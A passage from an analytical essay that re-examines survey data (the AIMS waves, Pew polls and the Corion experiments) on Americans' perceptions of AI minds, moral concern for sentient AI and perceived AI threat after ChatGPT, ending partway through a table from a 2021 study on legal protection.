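This result is surprising if ChatGPT raised the ratings in Main 2023. If people had been picturing ChatGPT when they rated AI, language models should have scored about as high. Perhaps they were rating the most impressive AI they could imagine or had heard about, and found the real product less impressive. The definitions may also have contributed. Respondents read that large language models are "algorithms" that process text, while robots/AIs were defined as "intelligent entities", which are easier to credit with a mind. ChatGPT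 could still have raised the ratings indirectly, by making people think that more advanced systems must exist elsewhere.

Pauketat and colleagues then used exploratory factor analysis to look for a few underlying dimensions that would explain which of the 14 ratings go up and down together from one person to the next. They compared the fit of one, two and three dimensions using an error measure called RMSEA, on which 0.08 or lower is acceptable. RMSEA was 0.174 with one dimension, 0.117 with two and 0.060 with three. The loadings in the table show how strongly each rating is tied to its dimension, with values near 1 being the strongest.

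| Dimension | Ratings and their loadings |
|---|---|
| Cognitive–relational | Maintaining human-safe goals 0.87, being rational 0.85, being friendly with humans 0.85, thinking analytically 0.79, upholding human values 0.73, understanding human values 0.72, situational awareness 0.66, controlling themselves 0.50 |
| Self-direction | Seeking power 0.86, having their own motivations 0.85, deciding their own goals 0.74 |
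| Affective–experiential | Having feelings 0.67, experiencing emotions 0.64 |

The remaining rating, self-awareness, was related almost equally to the first two dimensions (0.39 and 0.38) and less strongly to the third (0.25).

Experience remains a separate dimension, but agency divides in two. People who thought language models reasoned well also tended to think them friendly and safe, and these views did little to predict whether they thought the models had goals of their own. The AIMS index covers only the first kind of agency, which it measures as analytical thinking and rationality. It would miss a growing belief that AI has its own goals, except for what the anthropomorphism question about intentions captures.

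The three dimensions account for 39%, 22% and 12% of the variation in the answers. These percentages measure how much people differ along each dimension, not how much of it they attribute to AI. If everyone had rated language models at 90 for rationality, that item would contribute nothing to the variation. The percentages also depend on how many questions cover each dimension, and only two of the 14 were about feelings. Adding questions about pain, fear and pleasure would probably have increased the third dimension's share. The percentages therefore don't support the inference Pauketat and colleagues draw from them, that people may see digital minds as consisting more of cognitive and relational capacities than of experiential ones. The 23-point gap between the average ratings for thinking and feeling in the main waves is better evidence that people see more thinking than feeling in AI.

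The Supplement also included the question "Do you think ChatGPT is sentient?", and 10% said yes. Since 20% thought that some existing AI was sentient, at least half of them did not say so of ChatGPT. Many of them may have been thinking of robots, or of systems they knew only from films and news stories. About as many people thought some AI was sentient in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and even in late 2024 most respondents in the main sample did not report ever having had a conversation with an AI.

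## Moral concern: which measures rose and which did not

In the summary of their paper, Anthis and colleagues write that moral concern for AI was higher than predicted in 2021 and increased significantly in 2023. As examples, they report that 71% of people agree that sentient AI deserves respect and 38% support legal rights for it. But agreement about respect was higher in 2021, at 74.9%, and support for legal rights was about the same, at 37.2%. The measure that did rise was the index of concern for named kinds of AI, by about a tenth of a point on a scale from 1 to 5.

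### Ratings of 11 kinds of AI

Respondents rated how much moral concern they thought they should show for each kind, from 1 ("less concern") to 5 ("more concern"). These labels are vague. Someone who thinks a cleaning robot deserves no concern has to choose 1, and someone who thinks it deserves a little might choose 1 too. The labels also encourage people to compare the kinds with one another, which they can do without deciding whether any of them matters much.

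| Kind of AI | Average in 2023 | Significant rise for Anthis and colleagues | Significant rise for Pauketat and colleagues, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact digital copies of human brains | 3.43 | Yes | No |
| Human-like companion robots | 3.34 | Yes | No |
| Human-like retail robots | 3.11 | Yes | No |
| Animal-like companion robots | 3.10 | Yes | Yes |
| Exact digital copies of animals | 3.07 | Yes | No |
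| AI personal assistants | 3.02 | Yes | No |
| Complex language algorithms | 2.90 | Yes | No |
| Machine-like factory production robots | 2.78 | Yes | No |
| Machine-like cleaning robots | 2.66 | Yes | No |
| Virtual avatars | 2.63 | Yes | No |
| AI video game characters | 2.46 | No | No |

In their summary of the 2021 results, Pauketat and colleagues give averages of 3.33 for copies of human brains and 2.46 for video game characters. The average for brain copies therefore rose by 0.10, while the average for video game characters did not change.

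The whole index probably rose by roughly 0.1, from about 2.85 in 2021 to 2.95 in 2023, the average of the 2023 ratings in the table. A single rating has to change by about 0.10 to be significant at the usual cutoff, so if ten ratings rose significantly and one stayed level, the index rose by at least 0.09. In their September 2023 report, Pauketat and colleagues did not find a significant rise in the index after correcting for multiple comparisons. If they used the common false discovery rate of 0.05, the index can't have risen by much more than 0.12.

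A rise of that size has a p-value of about 0.01. It could pass the looser correction in the later paper and fail the stricter one, and that may be the only reason the two analyses differ on the index. The choice of correction doesn't explain why Anthis and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001, which would require a rise of about 0.13. The change is small in practice. If you picked one person at random from each wave, the 2023 respondent would have the higher average about 53% of the time.

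The ten rising ratings are much weaker evidence than ten separate findings would be, because people who rate one kind of AI highly tend to rate the others highly too. If the 11 ratings were unrelated, averaging them would cancel out most of the differences between people, and the index would have a standard deviation of about 0.37. The 2024 figures from Pauketat and colleagues imply one of about 0.96, which requires the ratings to correlate with one another at around 0.6. In both waves, the kind of AI accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the answers, and much of the rest came from some people generally giving higher ratings than others. A few more people who give high ratings in the 2023 sample would have raised nearly every average.

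### Statements about sentient AI

Anthis and colleagues found no significant change between 2021 and 2023 in the average answer to any statement about how people should treat sentient AI, or to any policy for protecting it. The table shows the share who agreed, among those with an opinion. The p-values are calculated from the percentages and effective sample sizes, assuming that 17% chose "No opinion" in each wave.

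| Statement about sentient robots/AIs | 2021 | 2023 | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deserve protection from people who enjoy causing them pain | 81.6% | 77.2% | −4.4 | 0.03 |
| Deserve to be treated with respect | 74.9% | 71.1% | −3.8 | 0.08 |
| Damaging them physically without their consent is wrong | 67.8% | 65.1% | −2.7 | 0.24 |
| Support for welfare standards that protect them | 59.0% | 57.5% | −1.5 | 0.54 |
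| Deserve to be included in the moral circle | 48.3% | 44.6% | −3.7 | 0.13 |
| Support for granting them legal rights | 37.2% | 37.7% | +0.5 | 0.82 |

Five of the six percentages fell. The drop on protection from sadists would be statistically significant on its own, but it is one of dozens of comparisons, and the test on average answers showed no significant change. The five falls are also not independent evidence, for the same reason as with the ratings. In September 2023, Pauketat and colleagues treated the decline as a non-significant trend, which seems right.

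A sizeable increase is unlikely for some of these statements. Allowing for sampling error, agreement that sentient AI deserves respect could have risen by at most about half a point, and agreement that it belongs in the moral circle by about one point. Support for legal rights could have risen or fallen by four or five points.

Anthis and colleagues also asked about other protections, and support in 2023 ranged widely:

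- 65.2% supported safeguards on scientific research that protect the well-being of sentient AI.
- 56.0% supported a global ban on developing applications that put the welfare of AI at risk.
- 55.8% supported campaigns against the exploitation of sentient AI.
- 52.0% supported asking governments and companies to fund research that protects it.
- 49.2% supported a ban on using it in medical experiments without its consent.
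- 47.9% supported a ban on using it for labour without its consent.
- 35.6% would consider joining a public demonstration against its mistreatment.

Rules that bind scientists were popular, but people were less willing to give AI a legal claim of its own or to protest on its behalf. Support for the three proposed bans on sentience-related technologies rose by two to four points, but someone can favour such a ban out of fear as easily as out of concern for AI.

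Respondents also judged animals and the environment on two of the same statements, one about the moral circle and one about whether welfare is a major social issue. In both 2021 and 2023, they rated AI well below the other two. On the moral circle, the differences between AI, animals and the environment accounted for 24% of the variation in answers in 2021 and 25% in 2023. People therefore distinguish far more sharply between AI and animals than between a robot companion and a factory robot, and that distinction did not fade after ChatGPT. On welfare as a social issue, the share fell from 34% to 29%, so the gap may have narrowed a little, though a drop in concern for animals or the environment could have the same effect.

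### How ratings can rise while agreement does not

Both changes are small. The index rose by about 0.1 standard deviations, and the six statements in the second table changed by between −0.15 and +0.01 standard deviations (assuming that opinion follows a bell curve). But the index and the statements moved in different directions, which could be due to a difference between the two kinds of question.

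The statements are about an AI that can suffer, so even people who think no machine ever will can agree with them. The ratings don't specify that the AI can suffer, so people rating their concern for companion robots have to decide for themselves whether the robots feel anything, and their answers probably reflect their doubt.

Suppose someone's concern for companion robots equals the concern they would owe a robot that feels, scaled down by their doubt that these robots feel. Between 2021 and 2023, the average ratings for current AI's emotions and feelings rose from 34 to a little under 37 out of 100, a relative increase of about 8%. The concern index stood about 1.85 points above the bottom of its scale in 2021. If concern rose in proportion to perceived feeling, the index would have gone up by about 0.15. That is slightly more than it did, so the rise in perceived feeling was large enough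 to account for the whole rise in the index. Answers to the statements would not have changed, because the statements are about AI that is already assumed to be sentient. Real people don't calculate their concern this way, and many have other reasons for it, such as attachment to a robot or dislike of cruelty.

In the Supplement, Anthis and colleagues asked what humanity should do "if a large language model develops the capacity to suffer". 67.9% agreed that we must not cause it unnecessary suffering, 56.9% that we must pay more attention to the welfare of such models, and 50.4% that we must respect their personhood. In Main 2023, a few weeks earlier, "complex language algorithms" had an average concern rating of 2.90, just below the middle of the scale. The scales are too different to compare directly, but people can be lukewarm about language models as they imagine them now and still accept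 obligations to one that can suffer.

The parallel 2024 Prolific sample provides another check because its respondents were more sceptical about existing AI. Of these respondents, 64% said that no current AI was sentient, compared with 45% of the main panel sample. If the ratings depend on such beliefs more than the statements do, Prolific respondents should have scored much lower than the main panel on the ratings but only slightly lower on the statements. Pauketat and colleagues found roughly this pattern.

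| Index | Main 2024 | Prolific | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for named kinds of AI (1–5) | 2.94 | 2.51 | 0.45 |
| Six statements on the treatment of AI (1–7) | 3.98 | 3.79 | 0.14 |
| Nine statements on policy and activism (1–7) | 3.81 | 3.58 | 0.16 |

The first gap is about three times as large as the other two. Beliefs about AI's mind probably don't fully explain this, since the two samples differed by only about 0.22 standard deviations on the mind perception index. The ratings depend strongly on who is answering.

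### The index and the statements in late 2024

The index was 2.94 in Main 2024, almost the same as in spring 2023 (2.95). The 2024 figure is unweighted, but weighting would probably change it very little (by less than 0.04), as with mind perception.

The rise in concern for named kinds of AI seems to have lasted. The evidence is modest, because the difference between two waves has a margin of error of about ±0.08, nearly as large as the rise itself. The 2021–2023 and 2021–2024 comparisons also share a 2021 sample. If the panels happened to supply respondents with unusually low moral concern for AI in late 2021, concern would look higher by comparison in both later waves.

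This persistence counts against the idea that the ratings rose because people saw more feeling in AI. Mind perception had returned to about its 2021 level by late 2024, so concern should have fallen too. The idea could still be right only if ratings for emotions and feelings held steady while those for thinking and rationality dropped. In that case, an index of 45.6 would require the two thinking items to average about 54.5, below their 2021 score of 57. That would mean Americans found AI less analytical and rational two years after ChatGPT's release than before it. This is possible if their standards rose a great deal, but I think it's unlikely.

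In 2024, the treatment statements averaged 3.98 and the policy and activism statements averaged 3.81, both slightly below the neutral midpoint of 4. An average just under 4 is compatible with majority agreement. In 2023, agreement with the six treatment statements averaged about 55% among people with an opinion (the figure for one statement comes from the Supplement). If agreement was still 55% in 2024, and supporters averaged 1.8 points above the midpoint while opponents averaged 2.25 points below it, the overall average would be 3.98. That could happen if opponents chose "strongly disagree" somewhat more often than supporters chose "strongly agree". The averages are therefore not evidence that agreement rose after 2023 or that it collapsed.

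### Wider concern, new examples or a general drift

The rating for video game characters stayed at 2.46 while the rating for copies of human brains rose by 0.10, widening the gap between them from 0.87 to 0.97. Agreement that sentient AI belongs in the moral circle fell by almost four points. A general widening of moral concern to include AI should have raised the ratings of all 11 kinds, especially the least favoured, and increased agreement with the moral circle statement. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that people may have warmed to the kinds of AI that most resemble living things. This fits the rises for brain copies and animal-like robots, but Anthis and colleagues also report rises for cleaning and factory robots.

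The one kind of AI whose increase Pauketat and colleagues singled out in September 2023 was the animal-like companion robot. Because the ratings have nearly equal standard errors, its average must have risen by more than the average for language algorithms, which still ranked seventh of the 11 kinds in 2023, months into the publicity about ChatGPT. These results are hard to explain by people picturing ChatGPT, which has no obvious bearing on robot pets. After 2022, many respondents who read "complex language algorithms" or "AI personal assistants" could think of ChatGPT, and a conversation partner probably attracts more concern than a vague piece of software. If that explained the increase, those two ratings should have risen most, with little change for factory robots or for copies of animals, which nobody had seen.

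Seeing one impressive new AI could have made people more generous towards all AIs. That would look much the same as a general drift up the scale, in which ratings rise by about the same amount for every kind of AI. Ten of the 11 ratings fit a drift. The exception, the rating for video game characters, is weaker evidence against a drift than it seems. Its change differs from that of brain copies by only about two standard errors, and a difference of that size is easy to find by picking the one rating out of 11 that didn't move.

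The rise in the ratings could come from a change in who was surveyed as well as from a change in public opinion. The Prolific comparison shows that recruitment can shift the ratings by 0.43 standard deviations, about four times the rise since 2021, and differences in the two samples' measured traits explained only 4.3% of that gap. A small change in the kind of person who joined the commercial panels after 2021 could therefore have raised the ratings without the researchers being able to detect or correct it. Judging by the Prolific gaps, a recruitment change that raised the ratings by 0.1 standard deviations would raise the statements by only about 0.03, too little for surveys of this size to detect. It would not explain the falls in the statements, but those may be due to chance.

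Two measurable influences look too small to explain the rise. The first is age, because Main 2021 was weighted to represent an older public. If people aged 55 and over rated AI 0.3 points lower than everyone else, correcting the six-point difference in their share would shift the index by about 0.02. The second is exposure to stories and news about AI, which rose between the waves and is associated with higher concern. In 2024, Prolific respondents reported much more exposure than the main sample, and the researchers estimate that this should have raised their concern by about 0.04. Even if exposure had grown that much between 2021 and 2023, it would account for less than half of the rise.

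Respondents also judged how connected each of the same 11 kinds of AI is to humans by choosing among pairs of circles, and Pauketat and colleagues found no significant changes in these judgments. Ratings of the mind of the average robot or computer stayed level too, so the rise in moral concern was not a general tendency to give higher ratings. Something specific to moral concern seems to have changed, in the public or in the panels. I find a small, fairly even rise across most kinds of AI more plausible than an explanation based on particular kinds.

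### Surprise at the 2021 level

The claim that moral concern was "higher than predicted" applies only to 2021. *Data Publication for the 2021 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, 2022) compared 77 results with the 80% ranges that four researchers had preregistered, and 53 of the results (69%) fell inside. The researchers guessed too low on 18 items and too high on six, which suggests that the public was more receptive than they expected. Anthis and colleagues later reported that approximately 80% of the results fell inside the ranges and called the predictions well calibrated, but well-calibrated 80% ranges should have contained about 62 of the 77 results.

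The predicted ranges for agreement come from only two of the four researchers. The other two did not count "somewhat agree" as agreement, so Pauketat and colleagues left their predictions out of the comparison, according to a note in the 2021 report.

Most of the moral statements did not surprise those two. Of the nine statements about treatment and protection, Anthis and colleagues report that just two fell outside the predicted range, both above it:

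- 87.6% agreed that it is wrong to blackmail people by threatening to harm robots/AIs they care about, against a prediction of 53–80%.
- 30.3% agreed that AI welfare ranks among the world's most important social issues, against a prediction of 7–20%.

These are also the only two of the nine that don't mention sentience. Someone can condemn the blackmail for the sake of the person being blackmailed, without caring about the robot. Agreement with the welfare statement is harder to explain without concern for AI, but respondents didn't have to rank AI against poverty or war, so agreeing required no trade-off.

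In March 2022, after data collection had finished but before anyone outside the team had seen the answers, the team also asked forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus to guess five of the results. Their median guess for legal rights was 14.8%, and the result was 37.2%. For AI welfare as a top social issue, they guessed 3.7%, and the result was 30.3%. Part of the gap arises because the survey percentages exclude people with no opinion, who made up 14.5% of respondents on legal rights and 11.9% on welfare. Among all respondents, 31.8% supported legal rights and 26.7% agreed about welfare, still far above the guesses. But the forecasters were within four points on whether AI could ever be sentient and on whether it may harm future generations.

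The forecasters could predict what the public thinks AI might be or do, but not how many people would endorse a kind-sounding statement about it. People who had barely considered the subject may have agreed because the statements sounded decent. Pauketat and colleagues considered this possibility in their report on the 2021 survey and were somewhat reassured by the answers to less friendly questions, such as the high perceived threat and the 80% who agreed that AI should be subservient to humans. But those questions also asked people to agree with statements. A habit of agreeing would raise support for both respect and subservience, so high agreement with both does little to rule it out.

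If such a habit is constant, it inflates the level in every wave but has little effect on the trend. The forecasts were guesses about a single year, so public support could exceed every forecast in 2021 and then not change, which is roughly what happened with legal rights.

The surprisingly high support for legal rights concerned a policy for sentient AI, and that support barely changed. The increase in moral concern came from ratings that did not ask people to suppose that the AI could feel. Public summaries have tended to run these two findings together, so a reader would naturally assume that the surprisingly high numbers were the ones that rose. The Sentience Institute's press release moves from surprisingly high moral concern to significant increases in it without identifying the measure that rose. An overview from the institute at the end of 2025 likewise calls mind perception and moral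 concern "surprisingly high in 2021" and adds that both had increased significantly by 2023.

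## Perceived threat, and whether it displaces moral concern

Perceived threat rose between Main 2021 and Main 2023 on all three statements that AI may be harmful, and this is the best-supported change in the AIMS data. The margins of error below use the effective sample sizes and exclude the roughly 11% of respondents who had no opinion.

| "Robots/AIs may be harmful to..." | Main 2021 | Main 2023 | Change | Margin of error |
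|---|---|---|---|---|
| "me personally" | 50.7% | 58.7% | +8.0 | ±4.6 |
| "people in the USA" | 64.5% | 70.4% | +5.9 | ±4.3 |
| "future generations of people" | 69.2% | 74.7% | +5.5 | ±4.1 |

In both waves, people saw AI as most dangerous to future generations and least dangerous to themselves. Perceived personal harm rose the most, which narrowed the gap between "me personally" and "future generations" from 18.5 points to 16. Perhaps AI began to feel more personally relevant once anyone could open a chatbot, but sampling error could easily produce a change of 2.5 points.

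In Supplement 2023, 48% agreed with the much stronger claim that AI is likely to cause human extinction, so many of the people who see a possible harm to future generations are probably thinking of something less severe.

Pauketat and colleagues report an average of 4.72 for Main 2024 on the perceived threat index, which runs from 1 to 7. The percentages for 2021 and 2023 can be converted to rough index scores by assuming that people who agreed averaged two points above the midpoint, people who disagreed averaged two points below it, and 11% had no opinion. This gives about 4.4 for 2021 and 4.6 for 2023. On the same assumptions, 4.72 corresponds to about 70% agreement, compared with an average across the three statements of 61% in 2021 and 68% in 2023.

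The rise in perceived threat very probably lasted. If agreement had fallen back to its 2021 level, more than half the people who agreed would have had to choose "strongly agree" to produce the 2024 average of 4.72. That average is unweighted, but the weights in the 2024 wave varied too little to matter much. Mind perception, by contrast, rose in 2023 and had returned to its 2021 level by late 2024.

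### Pew's readings before and after ChatGPT

Since November 2021, the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, has asked Americans in much the same words whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses, so its results don't share the weaknesses of the opt-in panels behind AIMS. Its 2025 report *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* gives the latest figure in this table.

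| Date of Pew survey | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% |
| December 2022 | 38% |
| August 2023 | 52% |
| August 2024 | 51% |
| June 2025 | 50% |

These readings cover the period between the first two AIMS waves. Concern hardly changed in the year before ChatGPT, even though that year included the LaMDA affair and the arrival of image generators. This counts against the idea that Americans were already growing steadily more wary. The increase came between December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, and August 2023. The open letter calling for a pause and a great deal of news about the dangers of AI also appeared in those months, so the timing doesn't show how much of the increase was due to the product and how much to the warnings.

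Pew's 15-point rise is about twice as large as any of the AIMS increases, but the questions measure different things. Pew asks whether people are more excited or more concerned, so a person whose excitement fades can move from "equally" to "more concerned" without becoming more afraid. The share who were mainly excited fell from 18% in 2021 to 10% in August 2023. The AIMS statements also had less room to rise, since most people with an opinion already agreed with them in 2021. Main 2023 took place in April and May, when concern may still have been rising.

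Both series rose after ChatGPT and then stayed high, so the AIMS increase is unlikely to be a result of who joined the commercial panels. Panel membership could still explain the much smaller rise in moral concern.

### Two reasons to support a ban on sentient AI

Support for the statement "I support a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs" was 57.7% in Main 2021, 61.5% in Main 2023 and 66% in Main 2024. It was higher still in Supplement 2023, where the questions about risk came first. The increase over the whole period is well established. The rise from 61.5% to 66% is only about two standard errors, so it is weak evidence that support kept growing after general worry about AI had levelled off.

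People can support a ban on sentient AI out of fear or out of concern for the AI itself. They might fear that a machine with feelings would want things for itself, resent its treatment or be harder to switch off. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argued from concern for the machines in 2021, when he called for a moratorium on "synthetic phenomenology", meaning artificial systems that have experiences, because such systems might suffer in enormous numbers. Pauketat and colleagues note that his call partly inspired the AIMS questions about bans.

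The researchers themselves classify the ban both ways. In the main surveys, they group it with policies people might support "to benefit sentient AIs". In the Supplement, they include it in an index of "caution towards AI developments", which they discuss alongside fear of extinction. The index averages it with bans on AI-enhanced humans and robot–human hybrids. Neither of those bans obviously protects an AI, so a high score on the index is a poor sign of concern for machines.

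Many supporters of the ban have some regard for sentient AI. In Main 2023, 61.5% of people with an opinion supported the ban and 71.1% agreed that sentient AI deserves respect. The two figures add up to 132.6%, so if the same people had opinions on both, at least 32.6% of them agreed with both statements, which is more than half of the ban's supporters. This overlap doesn't show that they supported the ban out of respect, since someone can think a sentient robot deserves decent treatment and still prefer that nobody build one.

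The evidence linking the ban to fear is more direct. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, asked 2,702 Americans in four experiments about the three threat statements and the three bans. The correlation between perceived harm and support for the bans ranged from 0.45 to 0.58, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, which is strong for opinion research. Squaring these figures shows that perceived harm accounts for only 20% to 34% of the differences between people in their support for the bans.

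Fear also better explains why support for the ban grew. If more people had come to support it out of concern for AI, agreement that sentient AI deserves protection should also have risen, but it fell slightly while perceived threat rose. People also thought sentient AI within a century was slightly more likely in 2023 than in 2021, which could have made a ban seem more relevant whatever their motive. AIMS had no question about supporters' reasons. Measuring the motives separately can come closer to identifying them. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), respondents judged whether society should protect the welfare of several groups "for their own sake", and separately rated the risks and benefits of AI with subjective experience.

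### The conjecture that fear lowers concern

In their report on Main 2023, Pauketat and colleagues suggest that attention to the risks of AI may trade off against moral consideration for future AI. They note that perceived threat rose while support for protecting sentient AI declined, though the decline was not statistically significant and concern for particular kinds of AI did not fall. They worry about a future in which people acknowledge that an AI can feel and still give it no legal protection, much as they treat farmed animals now. If the conjecture is right, a campaign that warns the public about dangerous AI could make life worse for AI that can suffer.

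Perceived threat might displace moral concern through moral typecasting, an idea the psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner proposed in 2009. They argued that people tend to see others either as agents, who do good or harm, or as patients, who have good or harm done to them. If so, someone who thinks of AI mainly as a potential attacker would find it harder to imagine AI as a victim.

The evidence for the conjecture is mostly correlational, and the correlations differ between surveys. In Main 2021, caution, as measured by the three bans, was not correlated with moral consideration for sentient AI. It was also largely unrelated to respondents' forecasts about a future world full of sentient AI, except that more cautious people expected AI welfare to matter less as a social issue in that world and expected less need to campaign for it. Both are predictions, and a cautious person might predict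 that society will neglect AI welfare and regret that it will.

The later reports describe this result more strongly. The report on Main 2023 cites it as a correlation between caution and "decreased concern for future sentient AIs". In their report on the Supplement, Pauketat and colleagues write that each wave suggests a link between more caution and less moral consideration. The 2021 report doesn't support that claim, because it found no relationship between caution and the main measures of moral consideration.

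The Supplement did find one. Three measures went together in what the researchers call a risk cluster: fear of extinction, perceived threat and support for the bans. Five others formed a morality cluster:

- how much mind people attributed to language models
- concern for language models that could suffer
- concern for how people treat AI
- positive emotions towards AI
- trust in AI

Measures in the risk cluster correlated negatively with those in the morality cluster. People who supported a bill of rights for sentient AI tended to score high on the morality cluster and low on the risk cluster.

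The name "morality" overstates the moral content of this second cluster. Its positive emotions included excitement, awe and pride, and its trust questions covered chatbots and game-playing AI. Someone who enjoys technology would score high on both without having any view about what humans owe to machines. The split may therefore be mainly between people who like AI and people who don't, with moral concern tending to accompany liking AI.

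The Supplement's wording probably made this more likely. Its statements about treatment left out "sentient", so respondents had to decide whether *robots/AIs* deserve respect. A person who distrusts AI and thinks it feels nothing has good reason to say no. In the main surveys, the same person could distrust today's AI and still agree that one able to suffer deserves respect. That would explain why caution and moral consideration were unrelated in 2021 and opposed in the Supplement, even if nobody's views had changed. This is only a guess, because the Supplement also differed from the main surveys in other ways.

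### Why a correlation within one wave cannot show displacement

A negative correlation in a single survey means that people who felt more threatened tended to show less concern at the time. The claim that fear *displaces* concern means that people come to care less as they become more afraid. In the invented example below, the correlation is negative in both waves, but fear and concern both rise from one wave to the next.

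| Out of 100 respondents | First wave | Later wave |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened and concerned | 25 | 31 |
| Threatened, not concerned | 35 | 37 |
| Concerned, not threatened | 25 | 22 |
| Neither | 15 | 10 |
| **All who feel threatened** | 60 | 68 |
| **All who are concerned** | 50 | 53 |

In the first wave, 42% of people who felt threatened by AI were morally concerned about sentient AI, compared with 63% of those who did not feel threatened. In the later wave, the figures were 46% and 69%. Threatened people were less likely to be concerned in both waves, but between the waves the share of all respondents who felt threatened rose by eight percentage points and the share who were concerned rose by three.

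Exposure to AI, through use or news, may also influence both attitudes. In the 2024 comparison between the main panels and Prolific, greater exposure went with more moral concern and less perceived threat. If that is true across the public, concern and threat would be negatively correlated even if neither affected the other. Pauketat and colleagues also found that age, gender, politics and religion were among the most consistent predictors of attitudes in the Supplement, and any of these could work in the same way.

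The direction of influence is also uncertain. The researchers point out that feeling threatened might stop people from seeing a mind in AI, or that seeing one might make them feel less threatened. In the second case, warnings about AI would not reduce moral concern.

Even if the correlation between perceived threat and moral concern came entirely from fear reducing concern, the effect between 2021 and 2023 would have been small. Perceived threat rose by 0.16 to 0.20 standard deviations, if opinion follows a bell curve. The expected fall in concern is that rise multiplied by the size of the correlation. Pauketat and colleagues cite guidelines under which a correlation of 0.16 is medium-sized for psychology and one of 0.41 is large. With a correlation of −0.16, concern would fall by about 0.03 standard deviations, and with −0.41, by about 0.07.

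Agreement with the six moral statements about sentient AI that have percentages above for both waves fell by about 0.08 standard deviations on average. That is roughly what we would expect from a strong trade-off between perceived threat and moral concern, but a comparison between two waves of this size has a margin of error of about 0.09, so the fall is equally compatible with no trade-off. Contrary to the conjecture that threat displaces concern, concern for named kinds of AI rose by about 0.1 standard deviations between 2021 and 2023. By late 2024, both that concern and perceived threat were still above their 2021 levels. Fear did not replace concern, though it could have kept concern from rising further.

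Many people also see AI as a threat while feeling moral concern for sentient AI. In Main 2023, 74.7% agreed that AI may harm future generations and 71.1% agreed that sentient AI deserves respect. These shares add up to 145.8%, so at least 45.8% of people with opinions on both agreed with both.

### Experiments on autonomous and sentient AI

An experiment can go further than a survey, because the researchers change one thing and see what else changes with it. The four experiments by Pauketat, Shank and colleagues bear on the trade-off indirectly. All participants read about Corion, an imaginary smart assistant that does calculations and summarises information. The researchers varied two descriptions at random:

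- **Autonomy.** Some people read that Corion could turn itself on and choose its own goals. When a breeze cooled the room, it started itself up and decided to read about wind. Others read that it could do nothing unless someone switched it on.
- **Sentience.** Some people read that Corion had sensations and moods, and felt intense pleasure at the breeze. Others read that it felt nothing.

The first experiment varied only autonomy, the second only sentience, and the third and fourth combined them. All participants then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues stopped working. They then answered questions about AI in general, including the three threat statements from AIMS, six statements about how people should treat AI, and the three bans.

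The table gives the effect of each description in standard deviations. Values for the third and fourth experiments were converted from the published test statistics. A dash marks an effect that was not statistically significant.

| Description and experiment | People | Perceived harm | Moral treatment of AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, experiment 1 | 254 | +0.28 | +0.44 | – |
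| Autonomous, experiment 3 | 741 | +0.24 | +0.22 | – |
| Autonomous, experiment 4 | 1,451 | +0.11 | +0.24 | – |
| Sentient, experiment 2 | 256 | +0.32 | – | +0.30 |
| Sentient, experiment 3 | 741 | – | +0.41 | −0.15 |
| Sentient, experiment 4 | 1,451 | – | +0.28 | – |

Describing Corion as autonomous made people see AI as both more harmful and more deserving of good treatment in all three experiments that tested it. This is evidence against a strong form of the conjecture, that anything that makes AI more frightening also makes people care about it less. The result also fits poorly with moral typecasting. Autonomy makes Corion an agent, which should make it harder to see as a patient, but in the first experiment people rated its capacity to feel much higher when it was autonomous.

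A weaker trade-off could still exist. Autonomy may raise moral concern directly, by making Corion seem more like a person, while the added fear lowers it slightly. In the first experiment, autonomy raised perceived harm by 0.48 points and moral treatment by 0.63 points on scales from 1 to 7. If each point of perceived harm lowered moral treatment by 0.3 points, fear would have lowered it by about 0.14 points, and the direct effect would have been 0.77. The experiment can't distinguish that from a direct effect of 0.63 with no reduction from fear.

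The experiments' effects on support for the bans are a further reason to doubt that this support measures concern for AI. Learning that Corion was sentient raised support in the second experiment and lowered it in the third. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that the third experiment may have differed because it took place after ChatGPT's release, or because it explicitly labelled sentience and autonomy as separate. They removed the labels for the fourth experiment and found no effect in either direction. Autonomy never significantly raised support for the bans, although people who perceived more harm were much more likely to want them. But the expected increase is only 0.06 to 0.14 standard deviations, calculated by multiplying the rise in perceived harm by its correlation with support for the bans, and an effect that small could easily go undetected in these samples.

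All the participants came from Prolific, whose members are less worried about AI than the general public and show less moral concern for it. Random assignment makes the comparisons between groups fair, but the size of the effects could differ among people who are more easily alarmed. Corion also does nothing threatening in the story, and readers can easily sympathise with it because its boss is unfair.

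A direct test would vary how dangerous an AI seems while keeping its abilities the same. Researchers could show some people a news report about AI causing harm and others a neutral report about the same system, then ask both groups how people should treat an AI that can suffer. If the alarming report raised perceived threat by 0.3 standard deviations, and a medium-sized correlation of −0.16 between threat and moral concern reflected cause and effect, moral concern would fall by about 0.05 standard deviations. Detecting that fall 80% of the time would take more than 6,000 people in each group, over four times the total number of participants in the largest Corion experiment.

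## What other polls on AI consciousness and AI rights show

Pew's repeated question supports the AIMS finding that Americans became more worried about AI after ChatGPT's release. No similar evidence supports the smaller rises AIMS found in mind perception and moral concern. Several other teams have surveyed Americans about whether AI is conscious or deserves legal protection, but none of the studies described here used the same question both before and after November 2022. These studies therefore show roughly what Americans thought at different times, but not whether their views changed.

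### Legal protection in 2021

Only one of these studies predates ChatGPT. In *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, Martínez and Winter (2021) surveyed 1,061 US adults about AI "capable of feeling pleasure and pain, assuming its existence". The paper appeared in late November 2021, while the first AIMS wave was under way. Martínez and Winter recruited through Prolific, which later supplied the parallel AIMS sample, and used its "representative sample" option, which sets quotas for a few traits.

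Respondents used sliders from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("as much as possible") to rate how much their country's legal system protects the welfare of nine groups, and how much it should.

| Group | Protection now | Protection it should have | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans in the country | 61.9 | 93.7 | 32 |
| The environment | 40.4 | 84.8 | 44 |
| Non-human animals | 40.8 | 73.0 | 32 |
| Humans born in the next 100 years | 34.4 | 70.0 | 36 |
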